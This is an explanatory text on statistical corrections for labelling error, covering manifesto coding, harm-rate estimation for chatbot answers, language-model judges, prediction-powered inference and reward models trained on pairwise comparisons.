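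The correction removes the bias but does not recover the information lost to labelling errors. With 1,000 answers from each model, the difference between A and B would be about 3.7 times its standard error if the labels were perfect, but with these coders it is 1.9 times, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Correcting the rates divides both the difference and its standard error by 0.75, so the ratio stays at 1.9. Raising it requires more answers or better labels.

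Checking only the flagged answers is a shortcut that measures the share of flags that are correct, but that share depends on how common harm is. It is 46% for model A and 25% for model B, because B produces fewer harmful answers for the coders to find. Multiplying B's observed rate by A's 46% would give 3%, when B's true rate is 2% and its correct flags make up only 1.6% of answers. The rates s and f carry over between models more easily, because they do not depend directly on how common harm is.

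### Why rare harms need many harmless examples

Most of the risk in this correction comes from misestimating f, the share of harmless answers that coders flag. If the tester puts f at 7% when it is really 5%, model A's corrected rate is (8.75 − 7) / (80 − 7), or 2.4%, less than half the true rate of 5%. If f is really 7% and the tester assumes 5%, the observed rate will be 10.65% and the corrected rate 7.5%, about as large an error in the other direction.

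Errors in s, the share of harmful answers that coders catch, distort the corrected rate much less. A tester who thinks the coders catch 70% of harmful answers, when they really catch 80%, will estimate that 5.8% of Model A's answers are harmful instead of 5%. Model A gives 19 harmless answers for every harmful one, so a small error in the assumed rate at which coders mislabel harmless answers affects far more labels.

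For a rare harm, the tester should spend most of an expert's time on harmless answers rather than dangerous ones. Suppose experts check 200 harmless answers and find that coders flagged ten. The estimate of f is 5%, but with so few answers the 95% margin of error is about three percentage points either way, and the corrected rate could be anything from 1% to 8.7%. Checking 2,000 harmless answers narrows the range to between 3.7% and 6.3%.

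The experts also have to be right that these answers are harmless. If one in 100 is in fact harmful, some of the coders' correct flags will be counted as false alarms, which raises the estimate of f from 5% to 5.75% and lowers the corrected rate for model A to 4%. Two experts should therefore review the answers that coders flagged and the first expert cleared, because such misses will turn up there.

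The formula can give a negative harm rate when a model is very safe. If only 0.5% of a model's answers are harmful, the coders will flag about 5.4% on average. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the observed rate will fall below 5% about three times in ten, which makes the estimate negative. The tester should then report that harm is too rare for these coders to measure, and not quietly replace the negative figure with zero, because averaging several zeros with a few positive estimates would overstate the harm.

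### What agreement alone can establish

Many projects have a second coder but no reference labels. In *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability*, Grimmer, King and Superti (2015) criticise the common practice of retraining coders until their agreement passes a threshold and then ignoring the remaining errors. They argue that ignoring these errors is safe only if agreement is near-perfect.

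If two coders agree on a fraction a of the documents, both may be right about all of those, but at most one can be right about each of the rest. Their average accuracy is therefore at most a + (1 − a)/2, or (1 + a)/2. InstructGPT's coders agreed about 73% of the time, so their average accuracy was at most about 86.5%, assuming that every comparison has a right answer. High agreement does not guarantee high accuracy, because two coders can agree on every document and be wrong each time.

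Grimmer and colleagues then ask how much more a researcher can learn by adding assumptions. In their example, 70% of the documents truly belong in a category. One coder is right 80% of the time and puts 62% of the documents in the category. The other is right 90% of the time and reports 66%. A researcher who averages the two figures will publish 64%. The coders agree on 70% of the documents, which matches the true share only by coincidence.

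| What the researcher assumes | True share must be |
|---|---|
| Each coder is right at least 65% of the time in each category | 45% to 98% |
| Each coder is also equally accurate in both categories | 64% to 97% |
| At least one coder is also right about every document | 70% to 76% |
| The two coders' corrected shares must also match | 70% |

The last two rows use the agreement rate. If at least one coder is right about every document, average accuracy is at its maximum of 85%, so the two accuracies must add up to 170%. If they are 70% and 100%, the first coder's 62% is corrected to 80% and the second coder's 66% needs no correction, but these shares cannot both be right for the same documents. If the accuracies are 80% and 90%, both corrected shares are 70%, and no other pair with the same total makes them match. Matching the shares gives a single answer only when there are two categories.

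The method is ingenious because it recovers the true value without any reference labels, but its assumptions suit harm labels badly. Coders in the worked case catch 80% of harmful answers and correctly clear 95% of harmless ones, so they are not equally accurate in both categories. Applying the method to their labels gives a harm rate of 3.8% for model A instead of 5%. In the researchers' simulations, the interval nearly always contained the true value when coders were equally accurate across categories and had labelled enough documents, but it did so only 65% of the time in a simulation that broke the assumption of equal accuracy.

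It is also optimistic to assume that at least one coder is right on every item. Both coders may miss a fluent falsehood, or a harm that requires medical knowledge to recognise. Grimmer and colleagues show how to relax this assumption by lowering the assumed average accuracy, which widens the interval.

For AI outputs, the method is more useful as a warning than as a way to correct a rate. The researchers applied it to 121 news stories labelled by two coders, who agreed on 88% of the stories and put 12% and 11% of them in the inequality category. Despite this agreement, the bounds on the true rate ran from 7% to 12%, and from 0% to 19% once the researchers allowed for the small number of stories.

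### Resampling and what it leaves out

Benoit and colleagues use resampling to address another source of uncertainty, which is that a party could have written many different texts to express the same policies. It might have added a sentence about crime, for example, or dropped one about schools. The method imitates this variation by redrawing a manifesto's coded units at random. In 2009 they published the resulting margins of error for every category and scale in more than 3,000 manifestos.

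The reasoning fits AI outputs even better, because a chatbot will usually give a different answer when asked the same question again, while nobody can ask a party to write its 1997 manifesto again. Resampling the labelled answers shows how much a reported rate might change with another batch. If several answers came from the same prompt, the tester should resample whole prompts rather than individual answers, because answers to one prompt tend to resemble each other.

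As with manifestos, though, resampling cannot show that the labels are wrong. With 1,000 answers from model A and an observed rate of 8.75%, it gives a 95% interval of about 7% to 10.5%, which excludes the true rate of 5%. With 10,000 answers the interval narrows to between 8.2% and 9.3%, so labelling more answers makes the tester more confident in a wrong figure.

A tester can combine resampling with the correction by redrawing both the main sample and the checked answers, then recalculating s, f and the corrected rate each time. Suppose the main sample has 1,000 answers, and experts have checked 2,000 harmless answers and 200 harmful ones. The interval for model A is roughly 2.3% to 7.7%, which is wider than the interval from resampling alone and contains the true rate. Most of the width comes from the main sample, so adding labelled answers there would be the best way to narrow the interval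 further.

### Adding error to remove it

Some analyses, such as a regression that includes party positions and a dozen other variables, are too complicated to correct for labelling error with a simple formula. SIMEX, short for simulation-extrapolation, was designed for such cases. Cook and Stefanski introduced it in 1994 (Pina-Sánchez and Varela, 2024, *Adjusting for Random Measurement Error and Misclassification Using SIMEX*).

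The researcher adds more error to the data, records how the result changes, and extends the trend back to zero error. Suppose each point to the right on rile truly goes with one extra unit of defence spending. Parties' true positions have a standard deviation of 20, and the errors have a standard deviation of 10, or a variance of 100.

| Error in the scores | Error variance | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|
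| Original error | 100 | 0.80 |
| Original error plus as much again | 200 | 0.67 |
| Original error plus twice as much again | 300 | 0.57 |
| None (extrapolated) | 0 | 0.97 |

The estimate of 0.97 comes from fitting a curve through the three slopes above it. The true slope is 1, so the method removes most of the bias. A straight line through the first two slopes would give 0.93. The choice of curve matters more when the errors are large.

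In 2006, Küchenhoff and colleagues published a version of SIMEX for categorical labels, which randomly changes labels instead of adding noise to scores. If a researcher randomly changed model A's labels at the coders' own error rates, the observed harm rate would rise from 8.75% to about 11.6%, and to 13.7% after another round. Extending the curve back one round from the observed rate gives 5.2%. The direct formula gives exactly 5%, so SIMEX is unnecessary for a simple rate. It becomes useful when harm is one variable among several in a larger analysis.

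Benoit and colleagues used SIMEX, with their resampled margins of error, to correct what they considered biased inferences in prominent research. The replication page *CMP Random Error Estimates* lists two articles from 2006. In one, Adams, Clark, Ezrow and Glasgow studied why Western European parties shift their policies, how these shifts affect their votes, and whether niche parties differ from mainstream ones. In the other, Hix, Noury and Roland studied the dimensions of politics in the European Parliament.

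Studies of policy shifts are especially vulnerable to coding error. When parties' true positions varied widely, scores still had a reliability of 0.94 despite coding errors with a standard deviation of five points. But a shift is the difference between two scores, each with its own error, and parties usually move much less than they differ from each other. If true shifts have a standard deviation of eight points, the reliability of the measured shifts is 64 / (64 + 50), or 0.56. A regression on those shifts would underestimate the true slope by 44%. Comparisons between successive versions of an AI model have the same problem, because the change between versions may be small and each version's rate has its own error.

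How much correcting for measurement error changes a result depends on the calculation. Hanretty (2023), in *Taking measurement error seriously when comparing measures of party position*, compared the Manifesto Project's left-right scores with those in V-Party, a dataset of expert judgements about parties. The raw correlation was 0.54, which Hanretty calls "pretty lousy" for two measures of the same thing. A standard formula corrects a correlation by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Hanretty's corrected correlation was 0.76.

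That improvement is probably too large. Hanretty's program divides standard deviations where the formula calls for variances, which makes both measures look less reliable than they are. With variances, the corrected correlation would be about 0.59. Hanretty puts more trust in a fuller model that allows a different amount of error for each party. That model raised the slope of a regression of one measure on the other by about an eighth, from 0.33 to 0.38, which fits the smaller correction. Most of the disagreement between the manifestos and the experts therefore remains after allowing for random error.

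SIMEX will also give the wrong correction if the estimate of the error is wrong. If the errors in the defence example have a standard deviation of 10 but resampling puts it at 5, SIMEX will raise the slope from 0.80 to only about 0.84. This kind of undercorrection is likely because resampled margins omit errors caused by coders' habits. McDonald and Budge also dispute the estimates of random error, and using their figures in the same method would give different corrections.

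### Regressions with mislabelled variables

In a regression with one predictor whose errors are random, labelling error can only hide a relationship, so a finding that survives it must be real. Researchers often assume that this holds generally, but *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) shows that the assumption can fail badly in other cases.

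Their example uses 448,000 news website comments that people had labelled for toxicity. The researchers also labelled the comments with Perspective, a toxicity classifier from an Alphabet subsidiary. Perspective was right 92% of the time, but it disproportionately mislabelled comments as toxic if they revealed the writer's race or ethnicity. The researchers then tested whether toxic comments received fewer likes, accounting for whether the writer had revealed an identity. They found no detectable direct relationship between toxicity and likes when they used the human labels, but a small negative one when they used Perspective's.

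A tester could make the same mistake with AI outputs. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers are harmful in both English and Spanish, and coders catch 80% of them in each language. But they read Spanish less well, so they wrongly flag 8% of harmless Spanish answers, compared with 5% of harmless English ones. They will report harm rates of 8.75% for English and 11.6% for Spanish. Labelling more answers would make this false difference look more certain.

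TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared four corrections on simulated data. In each case a classifier had labelled 1,000 to 10,000 items, and people had labelled 100 to 400 of them. The classifiers were only 72% to 74% accurate. The mislabelled variable was either the outcome of the regression or a predictor, and the errors were either random or related to another variable. When errors in a predictor were related to the outcome, ignoring them gave an effect with the wrong sign.

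Maximum likelihood adjustment, the researchers' own method, was the only one that worked in all four situations. It first uses the human-labelled items to estimate how the classifier's label depends on the true label and the other variables. In the language example, this step would detect the extra false alarms in Spanish. For each item that nobody has checked, it weights the two possible true labels, harmful and harmless, by their probability given the classifier's label. It then estimates the regression and the error rates together, so the margin of error includes uncertainty about both.

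The other methods each failed in some situations. Regression calibration, which replaces each uncertain label with a prediction of its true value, worked for random errors in a predictor but not for systematic ones. Multiple imputation, which fills in the missing true labels many times and pools the results, worked for predictors but not for outcomes. A method that used only summary error rates did not fully remove the bias in any of the four situations, and it cannot handle errors that vary with another variable.

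A regression on the human-labelled items alone was unbiased every time, though less precise. TeBlunthuis and colleagues therefore advise researchers to try this first and use a classifier only if the result is too uncertain. They also recommend publishing the corrected and uncorrected results together. In a review of 48 studies that used trained classifiers on text, 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, 19% stated that mislabelling might affect their measurements, and only one applied a correction.

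These results depend on the assumption that the human labels contain no errors. The simulations used the true values as the human labels, but a real tester has only the labels that people assigned. TeBlunthuis and colleagues accept that the assumption is reasonable only when agreement between coders is very high. Allowing for both human and machine errors would require a statistical model that treats the true label as unobserved, and such models need stronger assumptions.

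Human and machine labels can also err in different ways. *Estimating and Correcting for Misclassification Error in Empirical Textual Research* (2024) distinguishes noise, which weakens measured relationships, from bias, which arises when false positives and false negatives do not cancel out. Its examples with language models show that correction matters most when a model makes one kind of mistake much more often than the other.

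### When the corrections work for AI outputs

The corrections are mathematical and work the same way whether a party or a chatbot wrote the text, but they depend on what the tester knows about the labelling errors.

| Method | Suits AI outputs when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix correction | Experts have checked a large random sample of the same model's outputs | The error rates come from different outputs, or coders flag harmless answers almost as often as harmful ones |
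| Bounds from agreement (Grimmer and colleagues) | There are two coders, no reference labels and fairly common categories | Harm is rare, or both coders make the same mistakes |
| Resampling (Benoit and colleagues) | The tester wants to know how a rate would vary with new answers | Coders share a habit |
| SIMEX | The analysis is complicated and the errors are random and of known size | The errors differ between the groups being compared |
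| Maximum likelihood adjustment (TeBlunthuis and colleagues) | The tester is running a regression and has some trusted labels | The trusted labels are wrong, or the errors depend on a variable left out of the model |

Every method that uses reference labels estimates the rate the reference labellers would have reported, so it cannot correct their errors. Suppose a panel of doctors misses 10% of harmful answers and labels 2% of harmless ones as harmful. If 5% of model A's answers are harmful, the panel would report a harm rate of 6.4% after labelling all of them. A tester who corrects the coders' labels against the panel's will also get 6.4%, even with unlimited data.

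When experts hold different standards, each standard gives a different corrected rate. Suppose one panel's labels imply that coders wrongly flag 5% of harmless answers. A stricter panel thinks some of those flags were right, which lowers f to 3%. If both panels put s at 80%, model A's corrected rate is 5% by the first standard and about 7.5% by the second. The tester should publish both rates. Similarly, Grimmer and colleagues suggest that if there is no true label, a researcher can read their intervals as a range of compromises between two coders' standards.

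Rankings can be just as sensitive to the choice of reference labels. Grimmer and colleagues simulated having a new coder relabel a standard test for programs that classify the sentiment of short phrases. When the new labels agreed with the old ones 80% of the time, the best program kept first place in only 76.8% of the simulations. A safety classifier that leads by half a point on one set of labels may well be the wrong one to pick.

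Using one model's error rates to correct another's results can show an improvement that didn't happen. Suppose a developer releases a new version of model A that still gives harmful answers 5% of the time but phrases them more subtly. Coders now catch 50% of the harmful answers instead of 80%, and still wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones, so they report a rate of 7.25%. Correcting this with the old error rates gives (7.25 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 3%, and the developer announces that harm has fallen by two-fifths.

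An old matrix can go out of date even if coders still treat every kind of answer the same way. Suppose they catch 95% of insults and 50% of dangerous medical advice. If two-thirds of an old model's harmful answers are insults and the rest are dangerous medical advice, the coders catch 80% of them. The developer then trains the model to be polite, and insults fall to one-third of the harmful answers, while the total harm rate stays at 5%. The coders now catch only 65% of the harmful answers, and correcting with the old matrix gives a harm rate of 4%. Estimating a separate matrix for each kind of harm would prevent this error, but not the error caused by subtler phrasing.

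The practical solution is to include the check in every round of labelling by sending experts a fresh random sample of each model's outputs, plus extra outputs of the kinds coders find hard. The tester then has to weight the extra outputs down so that the hard kinds count only in proportion to how often the model produces them.

Before trusting a comparison between two models, a tester can also calculate how much the coders' error rates would have to differ to produce the observed gap on their own. Coders reported harm in 8.75% of model A's answers and 6.5% of model B's. If they wrongly flagged 7.3% of A's harmless answers and 5% of B's, both models could have a true harm rate of 2%. Experts would need to check about 1,700 harmless answers from each model to have a good chance of detecting such a small difference in false-positive rates.

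## Combining human labels with labels from language models

Testers who use language models to judge AI outputs usually have people check a sample of the labels, and manifesto researchers have begun to use language models to code manifestos. Both groups need to know how closely the machine labels match human ones, and how to use a small number of human labels to correct many machine ones.

### Reading whole manifestos

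The 2025 study by Benoit and colleagues scored 235 manifestos in 21 languages without dividing the text into units or assigning categories. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote a short English summary of a manifesto's policy on each of six issues. Each model then scored all three summaries from 1 to 7, or returned "NA" if a summary gave no clear position. The models did this twice, once with worked examples and once without, which gave up to 18 scores per party and issue. The researchers then averaged these scores.

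The table compares these averages with expert surveys. It also gives the share of 23 coalition agreements whose position fell between those of the member parties, as theory predicts.

| Issue | Correlation of models with experts | Correlation of two half-panels of experts | Agreements in range (models) | Agreements in range (hand coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and spending | 0.87 | 0.88 | 76% | 36% |
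| Social policy | 0.92 | 0.91 | 75% | 45% |
| Immigration | 0.89 | 0.88 | 53% | 14% |
| European Union | 0.91 | 0.95 | 57% | 45% |
| Environment | 0.82 | 0.84 | 78% | 18% |
| Decentralisation | 0.49 | 0.78 | 43% | 61% |
| All issues | | | 64% | 38% |

Benoit and colleagues treat the correlation between half-panels as the highest the models could be expected to reach. That limit is slightly too low, because half a panel is noisier than a whole one. On taxes and spending, a perfect measure could correlate with a full panel at roughly 0.96. The models still did far better than the hand coding, which correlated with the experts at about 0.55 on that issue.

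The experts' scores are human judgements too, and they vary a good deal. In one of the surveys, the typical standard deviation among experts rating the same party was 3.3 points on a 20-point scale. Benoit and colleagues later claimed, in a heading above their summary of the study, that language models locate policy positions "Better Than Experts", but measuring how closely the models match the experts cannot show that they are better.

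Experts also rate a party from everything they know about it, while the models were supposed to use only the manifesto. This probably explains the poor result on decentralisation. Nearly all the manifestos favour some decentralisation, but the experts placed parties across the whole scale, presumably because they knew which parties did not mean it.

The models might also have relied on a party's reputation. To test this, the researchers removed party names from GPT-4o's summaries and had it score them again. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.99, but about half the summaries had no name to remove, and GPT-4o had written all of them from manifestos that included the names. GPT-4o also tended to infer a missing policy from the party's general ideology, and human coders tend to do something similar when they see party labels.

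The coalition test doesn't depend on experts, but it is easier to pass than it looks. If an agreement's score were unrelated to its members' scores and simply drawn from the same distribution, it would fall between those of two parties a third of the time, and within the range of three parties half the time. For coalitions of the sizes in this sample, that comes to about 47%. The models' 64% is better than chance, though not by a huge margin, and the hand coding's 38% is no better than chance. (The hand-coded immigration scale also relied on categories that the Manifesto Project introduced only in 2014.)

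The models were consistent. When the researchers repeated the work three months later, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.92 or more on every issue except decentralisation, where the correlation was 0.69. The main analysis took three days and cost about $1,100, compared with the researchers' estimate of about $96,000 for coding the same manifestos by hand.

### Fourteen studies coded again

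The manifesto study compares averages, but people who check a model judge usually compare individual labels. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, 2026) took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published political science studies, such as whether a text contains moral rhetoric, and drew 100 texts for each. Thirteen language models and the three researchers labelled all the texts from the same codebooks. The researchers were doctoral students trained in political science but not in these tasks, and they did not discuss difficult cases, so they had no chance to develop unwritten rules.

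| | Seven tasks with higher human agreement | Seven tasks with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the three people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between models and people (12 of the 13 models) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models match one person when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
| Models match one person when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |
| Chance that two random models disagree when the people are unanimous | 8% | 9% |
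| Chance that two random models disagree when the people are split | 25% | 24% |

Only Mistral 7B, the oldest model, did clearly worse than the others. The rest agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed among themselves, and they mostly disagreed about the same texts.

Subject experts also disagreed more on the texts that divided the language models. Five experts labelled 20 texts from one or other of two studies. They agreed with each other 93% of the time on the texts the models disagreed about least, but only 60% of the time on those the models disagreed about most, where guessing would produce about 50% agreement.

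Another 165 people, recruited online, each labelled 20 texts from one study. They also disagreed more about the contested texts, but were much less reliable throughout. On the easy texts in the two studies with subject experts, these crowd workers matched the three researchers 66% of the time, compared with 96% for the models.

For one task, which asked whether a text concerned an adversary's domestic politics, the researchers wrote a clearer codebook and labelled the same 100 texts again. Alpha among the three researchers rose from 0.27 to 0.64. They had seen the texts before and had written the new rules themselves, so some of that gain would probably disappear with new coders and new texts. But most of the recent models, which had neither advantage, also agreed with the researchers more under the new codebook. Two small models did worse, perhaps because the rules were longer.

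The researchers had reconstructed the main codebooks from the published articles, with help from GPT-5.5, and may have lost important distinctions. To check whether this affected the results, they repeated the exercise on three studies with codebooks written by experts. The expert codebooks also removed any advantage that language models might get from a codebook that a model helped draft. One of the three studies used British manifesto sentences from a 2016 crowd-coding study by Benoit and four colleagues. The original coders agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.45, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with them at about 0.44.

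Nakamura and colleagues conclude that human labels should not automatically take priority when people and models differ, because the text or the rule is often ambiguous. The codebook experiment supports this conclusion, but people can also disagree about a text that is difficult without being ambiguous. Coders might disagree about whether a chatbot has given a safe dose of a medicine, and so might models, even though a pharmacist could look up the answer.

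### Where the models did badly

Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) reported much worse results in *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*. They had seven models record 121 features of rituals described in 567 ethnographic excerpts. On the main set of 115 features, the best F1 was 0.41. The better models scored above 0.60 on features a text usually states outright, such as whether a ritual was a funeral or involved dancing, but below 0.30 on features that require interpretation, such as psychological discomfort.

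Some of the gap comes from the study's set-up. Several of the models were very small, many features had more than two possible values, and most features were absent from most rituals. A single expert also labelled nearly all of the 115 features, so any disagreement with that expert counted as a model error, and nobody knows how often another expert would have disagreed too.

Two people coded the other six features, which concerned synchronised behaviour, with an average kappa of 0.57. Models generally did better on the features that people agreed about. But for synchronised singing, where the two coders had a kappa of 0.92, the best model's F1 was only 0.75. Kappa and F1 are different measures, so the comparison is loose, but ambiguity is a poor explanation for errors on a feature that the coders agreed about so closely.

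Models can also give ratings that are consistently higher or lower than those of human experts. Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, had two models rate 171 countries on 53 indicators of democracy. GPT-4o rated about 80% of the countries as less democratic than human experts did, and Llama 3.1 rated 97% of them as more democratic. The gaps were widest for the countries on which the experts disagreed most. Averaging the two models' ratings removed most of the difference, but only because the models happened to differ from the experts in opposite directions.

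These models are old, and their particular faults may be gone. Good agreement on political speeches is weak evidence of how well a judge will perform on a different task, such as labeling manipulative chatbot answers, so a tester has to check the judge on the task it will do.

### What a judge's agreement score can hide

The usual check on a judge is how often it matches human labels, but mistakes in those labels limit that score. Suppose coders label 1,000 answers as harmful or harmless and get 100 of them wrong. The table shows how four judges would score.

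| Judge | Correct labels | Labels that match the coders' |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 1,000 | 900 |
| Makes 50 mistakes, unrelated to the coders' | 950 | 860 |
| Makes 100 mistakes, half of them the same as the coders' | 900 | 900 |
| Makes 100 mistakes, all the same as the coders' | 900 | 1,000 |

A tester who picks the language model whose labels best match the human labels will favor one that repeats the human coders' mistakes. Shared mistakes are quite likely, since a fluent and confident falsehood may fool both a hurried coder and a model.

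Testers sometimes ask an expert to settle the cases in which the judge and the coders differ. For the third judge in the table, the expert would read 100 answers and find that each side had mislabeled 50 of them. Another 50 answers would never reach the expert because the judge and the coders gave them the same wrong label. To find these errors, the expert also has to read a random sample of the answers that both sides labeled the same way. Five or six out of 100 such answers would be mislabeled.

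Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, propose estimating the limit by giving a sample to two people who did not help make the reference labels. If they often disagree with the reference labels, the task is hard or ambiguous. Xu and colleagues warn that pushing a model's agreement past that limit risks fitting it to the noise and personal biases in the human labels.

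They also use the extra labels to divide the model's errors into those caused by the task and those caused by the model. If people depart from the reference labels 20% of the time and the model does so 30% of the time, their formula attributes 20 / (20 + 30), or 40%, of the model's errors to the task. That is 12 of the 30 percentage points, which leaves 18 for the model. The split is only a rough guide, because the formula would attribute half of the model's errors to the model even if it erred exactly as often as people did.

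An agreement score also applies only to one version of the judge's instructions. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found that choices such as prompt wording or model could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. Benoit and colleagues tried nine wordings on 16 manifestos and found little effect, but they varied only phrases such as "This will be fun!" and did not change the scale definitions. A tester should settle the judge's instructions before seeing which model those instructions favour, and measure agreement again after any change.

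### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

A tester with a large set of doubtful machine labels and a small set of human ones can use both. Prediction-powered inference starts from the machine's average and uses the human labels to measure how far off it is:

estimate = mean machine label in the large set + mean (human label − machine label) in the sample

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies the method for language models used as judges. Suppose a judge labels 10,000 of a chatbot's answers and flags 900 (9%) as harmful. The tester draws another 500 of the chatbot's answers at random, and both the judge and human coders label them.

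| | Coders: harmful | Coders: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 40 | 10 |
| Judge: harmless | 5 | 445 |

If harmful counts as 1 and harmless as 0, the human label minus the machine label is −1 for each of the ten false alarms, +1 for each of the five misses and 0 for everything else. The average is −5 / 500, or −1 percentage point, so the estimate is 9 − 1 = 8%.

The 500 human labels alone would have given an estimate of 9%. The combined estimate is lower because the judge flagged 10% of the sample but only 9% of the large set, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a few too many harmful answers. The method's 95% margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the human labels alone. Without the judge, the tester would need about 1,100 human labels to get the same precision.

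The method works even if the judge is biased. Unlike correction by matrix inversion, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for model judges, it doesn't require a separate estimate of how many harmful answers the judge catches.

A bad judge can still make the estimate less precise. If the judge had wrongly flagged 40 harmless answers in the sample and missed ten harmful ones, the margin would be about 2.8 points, compared with 2.5 with no judge or with one that labeled every answer harmless. A refinement called PPI++ weights the machine labels, using the data to choose a weight that keeps the margin small. For the bad judge, the best weight is about 0.4, which reduces the margin to 2.1.

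Chen and colleagues tested several corrections on visitors' votes from Chatbot Arena. They used three pairs of models with 414 to 494 votes each, kept a tenth of the human votes as the sample, and had a judge, either GPT-4o mini or GPT-5.2, predict the rest. In three of the six combinations of judge and pair, the uncorrected 90% interval never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits of the data. PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. Matrix inversion gave intervals 76 to 96 points wide, which would be almost useless to a tester.

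But about 45 human votes, without a judge, would give an interval roughly 25 points wide. These judges predicted people's preferences too poorly to save any human work, and the correction only removed their bias. The savings in the invented example depend on a judge that matches the coders on 97% of answers.

Removing bias can matter a great deal when the judge's errors differ between the things being compared. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) illustrates this with an invented example, in which a student tests whether an instruction to write plainly improves a chatbot's answers. The judge tends to score long answers higher, and plain writing makes answers shorter, so the judge's scores show no measurable effect. The student then labels 15 random answers from each version without knowing which version they came from, and the corrected result shows that the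 instruction helps. Because the data are invented, the example shows how the correction works but is not evidence that 15 labels are usually enough.

The student labelled both versions, which is essential. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one set of error rates for two models can confidently put the wrong model ahead when the judge grades one model's answers better than the other's. Fiedler measures a judge's quality as the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. On a set of biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5. Prediction-powered inference generally needs human labels for each model, which costs more but avoids the mistake of sharing error rates.

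### Checking some answers more often than others

A simple random sample is wasteful when harm is rare, because most of the answers that people read will be plainly harmless. Design-based supervised learning lets the researcher check some answers more often than others, provided that the researcher sets the probabilities in advance. Each answer that people check gets an adjusted label, and the rest keep their machine labels:

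adjusted label = machine label + (human label − machine label) / probability of a human check

Suppose the judge has flagged 900 of 10,000 answers as harmful. People check 450 of the flagged answers (50%) and 182 of the others (2%). They clear 90 of the flagged answers and find two harmful ones among the unflagged. Each cleared answer stands for two flagged answers, and each harmful answer the judge missed stands for 50 unflagged ones. The corrected total is 900 − (90 × 2) + (2 × 50) = 820 harmful answers, or 8.2%. One more harmful answer among the 182 would have raised the rate by half a percentage point, so it would be unwise to make the unflagged sample much smaller.

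The adjusted labels are right on average, even though some are far from the real labels, which are only 0 or 1. A harmful answer that the judge missed, for example, gets a label of 50. The researcher can use the adjusted labels as the outcome in a regression, such as one testing whether harm is more common in Spanish than in English. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) tested the method on 18 social science tasks and found little bias and margins of error that were about right. The original version of the method does not cover regressions that use the labels as a predictor.

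Both methods require knowing each text's probability of being selected for human labeling. Nakamura and colleagues recommend sending people the texts on which several models disagree, which is an efficient way to find gaps in a codebook. But if a tester treats those texts as a random sample, they will measure the judge's errors on the hardest cases and apply the result to the easy ones too. The coders should also label the sample without seeing the judge's answers. If they tend to go along with the judge, the measured difference between their labels and the judge's will shrink, and so will the correction.

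### When the human label is the wrong target

The most important assumption is that the human labels are correct. If people make mistakes, the correction will move a good judge's results towards those mistakes. The coders reported harm in 8.75% of model A's answers when the true rate was 5%. A nearly perfect judge would report about 5%. If the tester used those coders' labels for the sample, the method would add about 3.75 points to a figure that was already right, and the many machine labels would make the wrong answer look precise. This becomes more likely as judges improve and coders stay the same.

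One remedy is to spend the human budget on fewer, better labels. In the sample of 500, a specialist could review all 15 answers on which the judge and the coders differed, and a random selection of the rest. If the specialist usually agrees with the judge rather than the coders, the tester should not use the coders' labels to correct the judge's.

Better labels do not help if competent people apply different standards, as the three psychiatrists did, because each standard gives a different corrected rate. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range. People mark each text as clear or ambiguous, and the researcher calculates the rate twice, counting every ambiguous text first as a no and then as a yes. If 60 of 1,000 answers are clearly harmful and 120 are ambiguous, the harm rate is between 6% and 18%.

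A researcher can estimate the share of ambiguous texts without having people read every one. The researcher first flags the texts on which several models disagree, then corrects the flagged share using a random sample that people have read, just as prediction-powered inference corrects a rate. If 8% of texts are flagged and the sample shows that this is four points too low, the estimate is 12%.

In its basic form, the range depends on the labels for clear texts being right, so it too misses any mistake that people and models share. Nakamura and colleagues also accept that the range may be too wide to be useful when many texts are ambiguous. Even a wide range can settle some comparisons. If one model's harm rate is between 6% and 18% and another's is between 20% and 25%, the second is worse under any reading of the ambiguous answers. If the second model's range were 9% to 15%, the tester could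 not rank the two without deciding how the rule applies to the ambiguous answers.

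## Training models on labels that contain errors

Opposite coding mistakes cancel in a manifesto score, which is an average, but not when a developer trains a model on the labels. Suppose coders reading 10,000 chatbot answers wrongly flag 50 frank answers about medicines and miss 50 insults. The harm rate they report is exactly right, but a safety classifier trained on their labels will tend to block medical answers and let insults through, including in similar answers that no coder has read.

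### From comparisons to rewards

A reward model gives each answer a number, its reward. Developers usually fit it with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

P(coder prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If two answers have equal rewards, the model gives each a 50% probability of being chosen. The probability rises to 73% for an answer that leads by one point and 88% for one that leads by two. Training adjusts the model to make the coders' recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the coder's choice, so it is 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point.

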